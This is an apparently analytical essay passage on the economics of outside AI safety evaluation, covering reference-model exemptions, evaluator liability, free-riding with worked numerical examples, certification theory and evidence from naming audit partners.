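Suppose a developer has released a large model, A, after outside evaluators tested it for biological risks. The developer now wants to release a smaller, cheaper model, B, without outside testing for those risks.

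1. The developer shows that A is a "safe reference model". A must have been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received the report on it. (A model that was already on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025 can qualify without this.) The developer must also have enough visibility into how A works, and no other good reason to think A unsafe.
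2. It looks for ways in which B could cause biological harm that A could not. If it can reasonably foresee a materially different one, the exemption fails.
3. It runs quick, up-to-date tests on B. All the relevant scores must be no higher than A's, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
4. It checks that no other known difference, such as weaker safeguards, would materially increase the risk. It must leave a safety margin for whatever it doesn't know.

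If B passes, the developer can release it without new outside testing for biological risks. B may still need outside testing for cyberattacks, because the comparison is separate for each risk. If A later loses its status as a safe reference model, the developer has six months to find another or do the testing it skipped.

A rival can rarely use this exemption, because it rarely meets the visibility condition. Under the Code, a developer counts as having enough visibility into its own models. It counts as having enough visibility into another developer's model only if it has everything it would need to carry out the full risk assessment itself, including the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Google could not get this from OpenAI's system card, however many evaluators the card named. A company might qualify if it had licensed another's model with full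 documentation, or if it were building on a model whose parameters are public and enough other information about that model were available.

The score condition also rules out the exemption for most new flagship models. OpenAI, for example, would have struggled to find an earlier model that matched Astra's record virology score.

For weaker models, the exemption is a sensible way to avoid duplicate work, but it has two gaps. First, a model from before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if no outsider ever tested it. This will matter less over time, since few new models will score as low as those old ones. Second, the Code does not clearly stop B from becoming the reference for a third model, C, and C for a fourth. Increases in risk that were negligible at each step could add up while the last outside test gets older.

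More often, rivals benefit from each other's evaluations informally. Samwald and colleagues encourage developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. Any developer can also read about an attack that defeated a competitor's safeguards and try it on its own model. This kind of free-riding leads to more testing, because the developer has to run the test itself.

### What can readers claim if an evaluator was careless?

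Usually nothing, if they only read a public report. American courts worked this out for accountants long before anyone evaluated AI.

In early 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, and supplied 32 signed copies. The accountants knew that Stern would show the copies to lenders, but not which lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1 million, but Stern was insolvent. A finance company called Ultramares relied on the balance sheet when it lent Stern money, and lost heavily when Stern collapsed the following year.

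In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make the accountants pay Ultramares for carelessness. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared exposing them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He did allow Ultramares to pursue a fraud claim, because an accountant who claimed to have checked the books without doing so, or who did not genuinely believe the certificate, could still be liable to strangers.

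Many American states now follow a somewhat wider rule from section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under this rule, a professional who carelessly gives false information for use in business can owe compensation to people outside the contract for their financial losses. These people must belong to a limited group that the professional meant to inform, or knew the client meant to inform, and they must have justifiably relied on the information in the kind of transaction the professional had in mind.

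Applied to AI, the rule would treat similar readers differently. Suppose a developer tells its evaluator that it will give the report to three insurers to get coverage. If the evaluator carelessly reports that a safeguard works, those insurers may have a claim. A fourth insurer that finds the same report online probably doesn't. A reader who ignored a clear statement that testing took only four days would struggle to show that it was justified in relying on the report.

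California's Supreme Court adopted the section 552 approach for careless misstatements in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), after investors in the failed Osborne Computer Corporation sued its auditor. The court reasoned that outsiders should be encouraged to rely on their own prudence, diligence and bargaining power. It wanted to discourage the kind of crowding out that worries people about AI evaluation. A bank can also protect itself by asking the evaluator to agree in writing that the bank may rely on its report, though the evaluator may well charge for this.

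One possible exception is that Section 552 protects a wider group when someone has a public duty to provide information. Readers of Illinois's compulsory audits might argue that they belong to such a group. But the state's law makes the developer publish the report, so it isn't obvious that the auditor has any duty to the public.

The other exception depends on the expert being named. When a company sells shares to the public in the United States, its registration statement can name an expert who has consented to the use of their report. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue that expert over a materially false statement in the report. The expert must then show that they investigated reasonably and believed the statement was true. A passing mention of METR as an outside tester would probably not make METR an expert in this sense.

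Section 11 also lets others check less. The banks that sell the shares must normally investigate what the registration statement says, but for the part that rests on a named expert's authority, they need only show that they had no reasonable ground to disbelieve it. The law explicitly lets the expert's work crowd out the banks' own checks, but in exchange it makes the expert liable to investors who never hired them.

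### What happened in mortgage lending

Before 2008, American mortgage lenders could rely on a simple outside measure of a borrower's risk, the credit score. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large government-backed buyers of mortgages, advised lenders to be cautious about borrowers who scored below 620. Private investors who bought riskier loans adopted the same threshold.

In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and colleagues (2010) compared borrowers with credit scores just above and just below 620, using subprime mortgages from 2001 to 2006 for which borrowers had provided little documentation. Someone who scores 621 is almost the same risk as someone who scores 619, and if anything should default slightly less often. But the loans just above 620, which lenders could sell much more easily, defaulted about 10–25% more often. Keys and colleagues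 concluded that lenders had investigated these borrowers less carefully because they expected to sell the loans.

Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, disputed the cause, arguing that lenders had adopted the cutoff directly from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's guidance, whether or not they planned to sell the loans. On both accounts, though, lenders examined borrowers less closely when their scores were above a cutoff that someone else had set.

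Investors did something similar with credit ratings. Manuel Adelino's *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?* (2009) examined mortgage-backed securities. Investors who did their own research would have demanded higher interest on securities that later did badly than on others with the same rating. They did so for lower-rated securities, but the interest rates on securities with the top rating, triple-A, which made up most of the money invested, did not predict later performance. Investors seem to have looked for problems mainly in securities that the rating agency had already marked as riskier.

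If readers of AI evaluations behave the same way, they will cut back their own testing more after a glowing report than after a mixed one, and so will be least likely to find a serious defect the evaluator missed when the report is glowing. This is a guess from another industry, and it fits some readers better than others. A mortgage lender could sell a bad loan within weeks, and an investor who plans to sell Anthropic's shares soon after buying them is in a similar position. An insurer that covers a model for a year keeps the risk, so it has much more reason to check.

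## How could free-riding make an evaluator test less?

A made-up example can show when free-riding would lead to less testing, and how that depends on who pays and what readers can see. Its figures keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates of real costs or risks.

Suppose a developer is about to sell a model to 20 customers. There is a 10% chance that the model has a serious defect. If it does and nobody finds it, each customer loses $5 million. An evaluator can look for the defect before the sale. Its testing effort, *e*, is the chance that it finds the defect if there is one. If it finds the defect, the developer fixes the model and nobody loses anything.

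Effort *e* costs $10 million × *e*², so later tests cost more than earlier ones. Raising effort from 0 to 0.1 costs $100,000, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 costs $1.9 million.

### What customers would buy together, and what one buys alone

Without testing, the customers face a 10% chance of losing $100 million in total, so their expected loss is $10 million. Effort *e* prevents a fraction *e* of that expected loss, so the customers' net gain in millions of dollars is 10*e* − 10*e*².

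Extra effort is worth buying as long as it saves more than it costs. The saving rises by $10 million per unit of effort, and the cost rises at a rate of 20*e* million dollars per unit (the derivative of 10*e*²). The two rates are equal when *e* is 0.5, which is the best level of effort for the customers as a group. The test then costs $2.5 million and prevents $5 million of expected losses.

If the customers split the bill, each pays $125,000 and cuts its expected loss by $250,000. A customer that refused to pay would save $125,000, and its expected loss would rise by only about $6,300, because the other 19 could still buy an effort of about 0.487.

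Suppose the customers reach no agreement and one of them pays alone. It counts only its own $5 million, so its gain is 0.5*e* − 10*e*². That gain is largest when 0.5 = 20*e*, at an effort of 0.025. The customer spends $6,250, which is less than METR allowed for one run of a single test. The other 19 free-ride and have no reason to add anything, because a little more effort would cost as much as it would save any one of them.

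*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) analyses the general form of this problem, in which people decide independently how much to contribute to something that benefits them all. It also works out how far government spending crowds out private contributions. In the example, a government grant of $4,000 would achieve nothing, because the paying customer would cut its own contribution by the same amount, to $2,250. A grant of $2.5 million would buy the best effort and displace only $6,250, so crowding out is a reason to avoid small grants here but hardly matters for large ones.

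More customers may not mean more testing. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* studied this question for computer systems whose reliability depends on many people's effort. When the participants are identical and their efforts add up, the total effort they make voluntarily stays the same as the group grows, while the best total rises. In the example, the best total would rise from 0.75 with 30 customers to 1 with 40, but a customer paying alone would still buy 0.025.

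A single large customer helps more than many small ones. Varian also found that the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others free-ride. If one customer were a bank with $50 million at stake, it would pay for an effort of 0.25 on its own.

Real people are more generous than this model predicts. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that in a model of this kind the fraction of people who contribute shrinks to zero as the group grows. That doesn't fit even the broadest facts about charity, so he concluded that people must have motives for giving that the model leaves out. METR's philanthropic donors presumably have some of these motives, so 0.025 is probably too pessimistic a prediction of what happens when nobody has to pay.

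### When the developer pays and customers can see the effort

Developers can recover some of the value of testing through their prices. Suppose the developer pays the evaluator, customers can see how thorough the testing was, and the developer captures 60% of the testing's value. At an effort of 0.3, each customer's expected loss falls by $150,000, so the developer can charge each customer $90,000 more.

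The developer's gain is therefore 6*e* − 10*e*², which is largest when 6 = 20*e*, so it chooses an effort of 0.3. The test costs $900,000 and the developer recovers $1.8 million.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to compare AI models. In its model, a private producer captures only a fraction of a benchmark's value to society, and so invests too little in keeping it accurate. In the worked example, whoever pays buys a fraction of the best effort equal to the fraction of the value it captures. The best effort is 0.5, so the developer, which captures 60% of the value, buys 0.3. A customer paying alone captures 5% and buys 0.025.

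Esposito and Zhang also argue that accurate testing gets more expensive as models improve. Easy questions stop distinguishing between the best models, and only scarce experts can write harder ones. Doubling the cost of every level of effort in the example would halve all the efforts calculated so far.

### When customers see only a name

Suppose instead that customers learn who tested the model but nothing about how. The developer pays a fixed fee, and the evaluator keeps whatever it doesn't spend on testing.

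Customers can't tell an effort of 0.3 from an effort of 0, so they will pay the same price for the model either way. The developer therefore gains nothing by asking for more effort. In a single deal, an evaluator that cares only about money has no reason to make that effort, so it does no real testing.

A clean report wouldn't show whether the evaluator had done much testing. Even with an effort of 0.5, an evaluator would find a defect in only 5% of the models it tested and report nothing wrong with the other 95%. An evaluator that did no testing could report nothing wrong every time. The chance of a defect is about 5.3% after a clean report from the first evaluator, but still 10% after one from the second. A customer would have to follow many evaluations to work out which kind of evaluator it was dealing with.

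Customers who understood this would pay nothing extra for the evaluator's name, and the developer might stop hiring evaluators. If customers instead wrongly assumed an effort of 0.3, each would pay $90,000 more for a model that nobody had properly tested.

Even if all 20 customers paid their full share, an evaluator whose effort they couldn't see could take the money and do very little testing, so free-riding doesn't cause this problem.

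Governments would face the same difficulty. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must hire licensed private regulators. In the model, good regulators have to spend more on tools and staff, and the government can't tell which regulators are good. A flat payment to every regulator doesn't improve quality, because careless ones receive it too.

### What a reputation has to be worth

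An evaluator that hopes for more work has a reason to be careful. Suppose a missed defect is discovered half the time, and the evaluator then loses $120 million in future business. Its expected loss from missed defects, in millions of dollars, is 0.1 × 0.5 × 120 × (1 − *e*), or 6(1 − *e*). Each unit of effort now saves it $6 million, so it raises its effort until the marginal cost, 20*e*, equals 6, which gives *e* = 0.3.

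This matches the developer's choice because the evaluator loses an average of $60 million per missed defect, which is 60% of the customers' $100 million. Under Varian's rule for closing the rest of the gap, whoever can prevent a failure most cheaply should face a fine equal to the costs the failure imposes on others. Only half of missed defects come to light in the example, so the evaluator would have to lose $200 million each time one does to choose 0.5.

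| Arrangement with one evaluator | Effort | Cost of testing | Customers' remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers see only a name, single deal | 0 | $0 | $10 million |
| One customer pays alone | 0.025 | $6,250 | $9.75 million |
| Developer pays, customers see the effort | 0.3 | $900,000 | $7 million |
| Customers see only a name, evaluator could lose $120 million | 0.3 | $900,000 | $7 million |
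| Best for all customers together | 0.5 | $2.5 million | $5 million |

The result depends heavily on the two new assumptions. If only one missed defect in ten came to light, effort would fall to 0.06. The evaluator's loss is also limited to the business it has. An evaluator with $71 million to lose, the amount of METR's funding commitments in 2026, would choose an effort of about 0.18.

A large penalty could also deter an evaluator from taking the job. At an effort of 0.3, the evaluator spends $900,000 on testing and expects to lose another $4.2 million in future business. It would want at least $5.1 million to take the job, unless turning it down would also damage its reputation. The developer gains only $1.8 million from the test, so it wouldn't pay that much. In a market like this, the most reputable evaluators might refuse the riskiest work. Evidence from auditing, credit rating and similar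 industries would help show how far reputation disciplines evaluators in practice.

Bova and colleagues found that the form of a reward matters as well as its size. One scheme in their model pays private regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. But companies behave safely when they see that their regulator is good, so a good regulator has nobody to catch and earns no return on its investment. Regulators then stop investing, and the companies become unsafe again.

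A second scheme pays every regulator but takes the money back if the government discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company. A good regulator keeps its payment because the companies behave. In the simulations, many, but not all, regulators became good in the cases where society most needed them. The scheme still requires the government to be able to discover what a regulator missed.

In the worked example, a $60 million bounty for each defect found would also produce an effort of 0.3. The bounty works there only because the chance of a defect stays at 10% however the developer behaves.

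### When two evaluators rely on each other

System cards often name several evaluators, who can also free-ride. Suppose two evaluators test the model separately, so that one missing the defect doesn't make the other more likely to miss it. Customers blame them only if both miss the defect and it later comes to light, and each then loses $120 million.

The first evaluator now expects to lose 6(1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂), where *e*₁ is its own effort and *e*₂ is the other's. It increases its effort until 6(1 − *e*₂) = 20*e*₁. If both choose the same effort *e*, then 6 = 26*e*, so *e* is about 0.23. Each evaluator misses 77% of defects, and both miss 59%, so together they find 41%.

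If each evaluator answers for its own misses instead, the other's work no longer protects it. Each chooses 0.3, as it would alone, so together they miss 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, and find 51%.

Free-riding therefore lowers the share of defects found by 10 percentage points, though two evaluators who free-ride on each other still find more than the 30% that one would find alone. In other cases, two can find less than one. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models a team whose members suffer only if all of them miss an error. Each member works less as the team grows, and the whole team can become less reliable, depending on how quickly the cost of checking falls when a member relaxes. If each evaluator in the example stood to lose $320 million, one alone would find 80% of defects, but two would each find about 44% and together only 69%.

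Evaluators test even less when they share the blame. If two evaluators split a $120 million loss equally, each tests enough to find about 13% of defects. Together they find 24%, fewer than one evaluator working alone. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied teams whose members hide their effort and concluded that good incentives may require rewards and penalties that don't simply divide up the team's result. In this example, that means each evaluator has to face the full $120 million loss.

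France has required public companies to have two auditors since 1966, and Denmark dropped a similar rule in 2005 after 75 years. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) models this practice and finds that two big firms produce evidence as precise as one big firm alone. A big firm and a small one together produce less precise evidence, because the small firm has higher costs and less to lose from a mistake, and the two can free-ride on each other. This result is theoretical, and the studies of real audits that the paper cites have mixed findings.

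If free-riding between accounting firms carries over to AI evaluation, pairing a government institute with a start-up could be worse than using the institute alone. But two accounting firms examine the same books, whereas AI evaluators often look for different things. SecureBio's biologists and Gray Swan's attackers could hardly do each other's work, so they don't have much opportunity to free-ride on each other.

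A second evaluator can also make the first more careful. If the two publish separate findings and one reports a defect that the other missed, everyone learns of the miss immediately. In the example, people would then learn of a miss whenever the other evaluator found the defect, and half the time otherwise. Each evaluator would choose a detection probability of about 0.43, and together they would find 67% of defects.

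### When a customer tests less because of a name

The customers so far have done no testing of their own. Suppose another customer has $100 million at stake and the same testing costs as the evaluator. If nobody else tests the model, this customer's gain from testing is 10*e* − 10*e*², so it chooses *e* = 0.5.

Now it sees a respected evaluator's name and believes that the evaluator tested with effort 0.5. It therefore expects half of all defects to be gone already, which makes its own testing worth half as much. Its gain becomes 5*e* − 10*e*², and it cuts its effort to 0.25.

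If the belief is true, a defect gets past both of them with probability 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%, so detection rises from 50% to 62.5%. The customer also saves almost $1.9 million on testing. If the evaluator did nothing, only the customer's own tests can catch the defect, and detection falls to 25%.

Detection falls just as much if the evaluator worked hard on a different risk, as with the bank that worried about its customers' account details.

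Relying on the name may still be worthwhile for the customer. Compared with testing alone, it leaves the customer $3.1 million better off if the evaluator did the work and about $0.6 million worse off if the evaluator did nothing, counting both testing costs and expected losses. A customer that relied on every such name would gain on average if more than one in six of the evaluators had really tested at 0.5. Crowding out is a problem mainly when most of the named evaluators did no testing, or when people other than the customer bear the loss.

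*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) describes a similar tension in a model of the stock market. Some traders pay to research a share. Their trades move the price, so other traders can learn from the price without paying. If the price revealed everything the research found, nobody would pay for research. But then the price would reveal nothing, and someone could profit by researching the share. So either prices leave some information out, or there is no stable outcome.

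A full public report on a model reveals much more than a share price does, so an investor who read one would have little reason to pay for the same tests. Unlike a trader, who profits from knowing something that others don't, a customer that finds a defect avoids its own loss even if everyone else copies its decision. This is why a customer paying alone still bought a little testing in the example.

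Grossman and Stiglitz also found that when a share's price becomes less reliable for reasons unrelated to the share's prospects, more traders pay for research. In their main example, the extra research exactly makes up for the lost reliability. Customers could likewise respond to an uninformative name by testing more themselves. But traders do more research because they know how unreliable the price is, while a customer who sees only a name may badly overestimate the testing behind it.

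### When free-riding is really to blame

Free-riding directly reduces testing when the users of an evaluation are supposed to fund it. If the developer pays instead, free access to the results does not by itself reduce the evaluator's fee.

Suppose ten more companies, each with $5 million at stake, use the model through somebody else's product and read the evaluation without paying anyone. The developer's gain is still 6*e* − 10*e*², so it still pays for an effort of 0.3. The best effort rises from 0.5 to 0.75 because more companies would benefit, but the amount of testing doesn't fall.

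The fee falls only if free-riding reduces what the developer can recover. A competitor might read about a flaw, fix it in its own model without paying for the test, and win customers by charging less. If this cut the developer's share of the value from 60% to 40%, effort would fall from 0.3 to 0.2.

A named evaluator will skimp on testing only if readers cannot see how much it tested, it has little to lose when a missed defect comes to light, and it has no other reason to do the work well. Even then, customers who know it is skimping can protect themselves. The serious harm comes when customers think the evaluator tested more than it did.

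Free-riding can help create these conditions, because checking on an evaluator is itself a public good. Suppose someone could spend $100,000 to find out how thorough the testing was and tell everyone, and that this would raise the evaluator's effort from 0 to 0.3. After paying the developer's higher price, each customer would be $60,000 better off. The 20 customers together would gain $1.2 million, but no single customer would spend $100,000 to gain $60,000. The developer would gain $900,000, so it has a good reason to pay for the check, provided customers would believe a check it arranged.

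### What the example leaves out

An evaluation can do good even when it finds nothing. A developer that expects thorough testing may build a safer model, whereas the example fixes the chance of a defect at 10%. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that outside audits can spread safety knowledge from one developer to others. This makes the best level of effort higher than the example suggests and gives competitors more to free-ride on.

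The example also treats every test as a separate purchase. A good test can take months to invent, but may then be fairly cheap to run on another model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly describes AI safety research as having high upfront costs and large benefits to others. An evaluator that charged only for running its tests would never recover the cost of inventing them.

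The example also leaves out evaluators' motives. Many people who work at METR or SecureBio could presumably earn more at a developer, and they are unlikely to stop testing whenever nobody is watching. Nor does the example include false alarms, lawsuits or pressure from the developer to be lenient. Who pays the evaluator can affect that pressure as well as the evaluator's budget.

The most important omission is harm to people who aren't customers. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that AI systems often harm people other than their designers or operators. If the defect in the example would also do $50 million of damage to non-customers, the best effort would rise to 0.75. If it would do $1 billion of damage, the threshold for a catastrophe in California's SB 53, the evaluator should test as thoroughly as possible. The developer would still choose 0.3 in both cases unless it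 had to pay for the damage, because non-customers can't offer a higher price for a safer model.

A customer can gain from relying on an evaluator's name even when strangers lose. Suppose the customer with $100 million at stake believes the evaluator tested at 0.5 when it really tested at 0.3. The customer cuts its own effort to 0.25, and together they find 47.5% of defects, slightly fewer than the 50% the customer would have found alone. The customer is still about $1.6 million better off because it spent so much less on testing, but everyone else the model could harm is a little less safe.

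## Does naming the evaluator make it more careful?

Naming an evaluator should make it more careful if its mistakes are likely to be discovered and to have consequences for it. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether AI evaluators test more thoroughly when developers name them. The closest evidence comes from accounting, where several countries have made firms identify the partner who led each audit. Audit quality rose after Britain did this, but careful studies of the United States and Canada found little change.

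### Why a name might help

If SecureBio reported that a model couldn't help anyone make a dangerous virus, and someone then used the model to make one, other developers might hire a different evaluator and donors might hesitate to fund it. An unnamed evaluator would probably lose only the client that knew about the mistake.

Forum AI recruits well-known people to judge chatbots' answers on politics and breaking news. Its *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that experts who have spent decades building a public reputation are harder to pressure than anonymous raters. This is plausible, but the company is describing its own product and offers no measurements.

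*Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) models when reputation keeps a certifier honest. A producer can bribe the certifier for a false certificate. Buyers discover a product's true quality after using it, and if they catch a false certificate, they never trust the certifier again. The certifier therefore weighs the bribe against all the income it would lose.

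An AI evaluator's temptation is more likely to be the money it saves by testing less, as in the worked example.

### Why it might not

A developer can name a respected evaluator in its system card whether the evaluator tested for four days or forty. If readers respond only to the name, the developer gets credit mostly for the evaluator's past work, and the current test adds little.

An evaluator can also have two reputations. The public may value it for being tough, but developers, who decide who gets access to their models, may value it for being quick, discreet and easy to work with. A reader replying to a post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, compared outside assessors to someone whose sibling confides in them. The reader's concern was that if they reported something serious, the sibling would stop confiding in them, but if they stayed silent, they would be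 complicit. Shlegeris agreed that the tension was concerning, though he said Redwood could survive without official relationships with developers.

The reader's example was Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. Andersen was one of the best-known accounting firms, and its role as Enron's auditor was public. The scandal destroyed the firm, but the risk of such a severe penalty didn't prevent the failure.

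According to *Intermediaries Revisited*, legal theorists usually assert that reputation makes certifiers nearly infallible, but have paid little attention to how certification markets other than credit rating work. Guerra (2001), in *Certification Disclosure and Informational Efficiency*, thought that credit ratings had stayed reliable because the agencies had a reputation and valuable future business to protect. By 2008, mortgage securities that the agencies had rated triple-A were failing in large numbers.

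### How a certifier can profit while revealing almost nothing

Even an honest certifier that knows exactly how good a product is may prefer not to tell buyers. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that a certifier with no competitors can earn the most by revealing only whether a product meets some minimal standard.

In the model as Guerra describes it, a seller knows how good its product is, but buyers don't. The certifier publicly commits to a fee and a rule for what it will publish. The seller then decides whether to pay. If it does, the certifier learns the product's quality at no cost and publishes what the rule requires. Buyers see whether the seller paid and what the certifier published, and then bid.

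Suppose the product is equally likely to be worth any amount between $0 and $100 to buyers. If the certifier publishes the exact value, its most profitable fee is $25, and only sellers with products worth more than $50 pay it. A seller whose product is worth exactly $50 would keep $25 after the fee. It would also get $25 without a certificate, because uncertified products are worth between $0 and $50 and buyers pay the average. Half of all sellers pay the fee, so the certifier earns an average of $12.50 per seller.

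Now suppose that the certifier charges $50 and publishes only that the seller came to it. If buyers expect every seller to pay, they will assume that one who doesn't has a worthless product. A certified product sells for the average value, $50. Every seller is therefore willing to pay $50 to avoid being taken for the worst, and the certifier earns four times as much from a certificate that contains no information about quality. The sellers are left with nothing after the fee, although each could have sold its product for $50 if there were no certifier.

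If some products are dangerous enough to be worth less than nothing, buyers might refuse to buy at all without certification. The certifier can then do some good by keeping the market open.

The result depends on several assumptions, and most of them fit AI badly:

- **The certifier has no competitors.** Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.
- **Sellers know their own quality.** A developer often hires SecureBio because it doesn't know how much its model could help an attacker. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, studied sellers who start out uninformed, and found that the most profitable design leads only some of them to get certified. Buyers then learn something about quality, but not everything.
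- **Buyers have no other information.** Guerra found that when buyers have a rough idea of quality, the certifier may publish a ranking, like a hotel's stars.
- **Every seller pays the same fee.** Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*, found that a certifier can earn its maximum profit while revealing everything if its fee depends on the certificate. With a flat fee, it has to blur the difference between good and bad products to earn as much. But their model leaves out the certifier's temptation to inflate a result that pays better.

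Lizzeri's model also assumes that testing costs the certifier nothing, so the certifier has no reason to shirk. The model explains why a certifier might withhold what it knows, but doesn't directly address how hard it would work to find out.

SecureBio and METR are nonprofits that publish much more than Lizzeri's certifier would. A system card with only the words "tested by SecureBio" comes closer to his certificate. Readers can tell from it which developers brought in an evaluator, but not how their models performed.

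### What happened when audit partners had to give their names

An audit partner leads the team that checks a company's accounts. Readers of the accounts have long known which accounting firm did the audit, but in many countries they didn't know which partner was in charge. Regulators who wanted partners to be named hoped they would take more care if the public could identify them.

Britain required audit partners to sign their reports for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared audits from the first year of the rule with earlier ones, and British companies with similar ones in the United States and elsewhere in Europe.

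Researchers can't observe the quality of an audit directly, so they look for signs of it in the accounts. One sign is abnormal accruals, the part of a company's profit that comes from accounting estimates and that its circumstances don't explain. These fell significantly after the British rule took effect. Companies were also less likely to narrowly meet an earnings target, and auditors expressed reservations about more accounts. Comparisons with other countries generally supported the conclusion that audits had improved. Audit fees also rose significantly, which could mean that partners did more work or that they charged more because they felt more exposed.

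The American rule was weaker. Since 31 January 2017, accounting firms have had to name the partner on Form AP, which they file with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator of public companies' auditors. The partner doesn't sign the audit report personally, and the form can appear up to 35 days after the report.

*What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) studied the first year of this rule, using between 2,203 and 3,226 companies depending on the measure. (Li also worked on the British study.) A before-and-after comparison suggested that audits had improved on some measures and become more expensive. Other changes at the time could have explained these results, so the researchers made two further comparisons, one with large companies that had already identified their audit partner at a shareholders' meeting and put the record online, and one with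 companies whose auditors had signed their reports shortly before the rule took effect.

Most of the improvement then disappeared. Only one of the nine measures of quality showed a significant effect, which was that companies included bad news in their profits sooner. Fees rose about 4% compared with the companies that had already identified their partners, but there was no detectable rise compared with the other group.

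The American study found no significant effect, but it was probably large enough to detect one the size of Britain's. Carcello and Li estimated that the British rule reduced their measure of abnormal accruals by 0.041. For the United States, Cunningham and colleagues obtained a range from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014, so any American improvement was probably less than half as large.

Their study covered only one year, and an effect might take longer to appear. *Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit Quality?* (2021) followed American companies for up to three years. Its summary describes an improvement, but the study found no significant effect when it used British companies for comparison.

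The longest test comes from Canada. *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality* (Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois, 2024) studied three rules that applied to different groups of Canadian companies over ten years. From December 2008, auditors in Quebec had to put the partner's permit number in the audit report. Auditors of Canadian companies that were also listed in the United States later had to file Form AP, and auditors of other Canadian companies had to print the partner's name in the report itself. The study made four comparisons, each using eight measures of audit quality. Three of the 32 results were statistically significant, all of them improvements, but one or two would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

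### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found higher audit quality and higher fees in the first year of the American rule. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that this study mainly compared companies with themselves a year earlier. Their own results looked similar until they added other companies to the comparison.

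*Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* (Dao et al., 2019) also found that naming was associated with better audits. But according to *Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit Quality?*, the companies in that sample had chosen to name their partners before the rule applied. A company may be more willing to name its partner when the audit is good, in which case naming didn't cause the better quality.

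The British rule took effect during a financial crisis and alongside other changes to company law. Bédard and colleagues suggest that such events may have affected studies that compare countries. In Canada, they could compare companies under the same auditing standards in the same economy.

American partners may also have been so careful already that naming them made little difference. Investors can sue them, the PCAOB can punish them, and their own firms watch them. Aobdia and Petacchi's *Consequences of Low-Quality Audits for Engagement Partners* found that, even when the public didn't know partners' names, accounting firms tended to replace a partner after a company had to correct its accounts, including on the partner's other audits. But naming also had little visible effect in Canada, where auditors face less pressure than in the United States.

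In Canada, printing the partner's name in the report had no widespread effect. This also counts against the possible explanation that signing a report affects a partner more than being named on a form. Naming an individual partner probably has a small average effect on quality, and the British improvement may be partly due to other events.

One American study did find a clear change in partners' behaviour, though not obviously for the better. Auditors sometimes warn that a company may not survive the coming year. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (Abbott, Boland and colleagues, 2022) found that auditors gave more of these warnings after the naming rule, and that more of the warnings were false alarms. A false warning can damage a healthy company by making banks less willing to lend to it.

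AI evaluators might react the same way. If people blame an evaluator by name for missing a danger but never for exaggerating one, the evaluator has a reason to report every doubtful result as alarming. Some people would welcome that caution, but readers would find it harder to tell which warnings mattered.

### Names matter more after a failure

Investors hardly react when an accounting firm files Form AP, which names the audit partner, but they do react when that partner turns out to have made a mistake. In *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Daniel Aobdia, Vincent Castellani and Paul Richardson report that when a company announced it was correcting its accounts, shares in other companies with the same audit partner returned 0.86 percentage points less than shares in other companies affected by the announcement. The difference was larger when the correction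 was more serious.

This is the penalty that supporters of naming hoped for. Companies have a reason to avoid a partner whose mistake at another client could lower their own share price, and partners have a reason to avoid such mistakes. The study doesn't show that partners worked harder as a result.

Blame can also fall on the wrong people. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, used confidential information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, but didn't say which partners were involved. KPMG's overall reputation did not suffer. However, Abbott, Barber and colleagues (2023), in *Is Audit Partner Identification Useful?*, found that the market penalised KPMG clients whose partner had changed, since the old partner might have left because of the scandal. Partners also change through routine rotation, so some of these clients were probably penalised for following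 the normal schedule.

That last finding is discouraging for AI, where developers name organisations and rarely individuals. If a large firm's reputation can survive a scandal like this, one missed defect may do little harm to a well-known evaluator.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

The audit rules added a person's name to a report that already carried a firm's name, so the firm's reputation was at stake even before the rules. When OpenAI names SecureBio, it puts an organisation's reputation at stake for the first time, which could have a much larger effect. None of the audit studies shows what would happen if the accounting firms were anonymous.

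In other ways, naming the evaluator should do less to encourage care in AI than in auditing. An audit partner's name goes with a published opinion on a company's accounts, and if the company later corrects them, everyone can see that the opinion was wrong. An AI evaluator's name may be published without its findings. Auditors also face inspections and lawsuits, whereas a careless AI evaluator has no comparable inspector and usually owes no legal duty to people who merely read its report.

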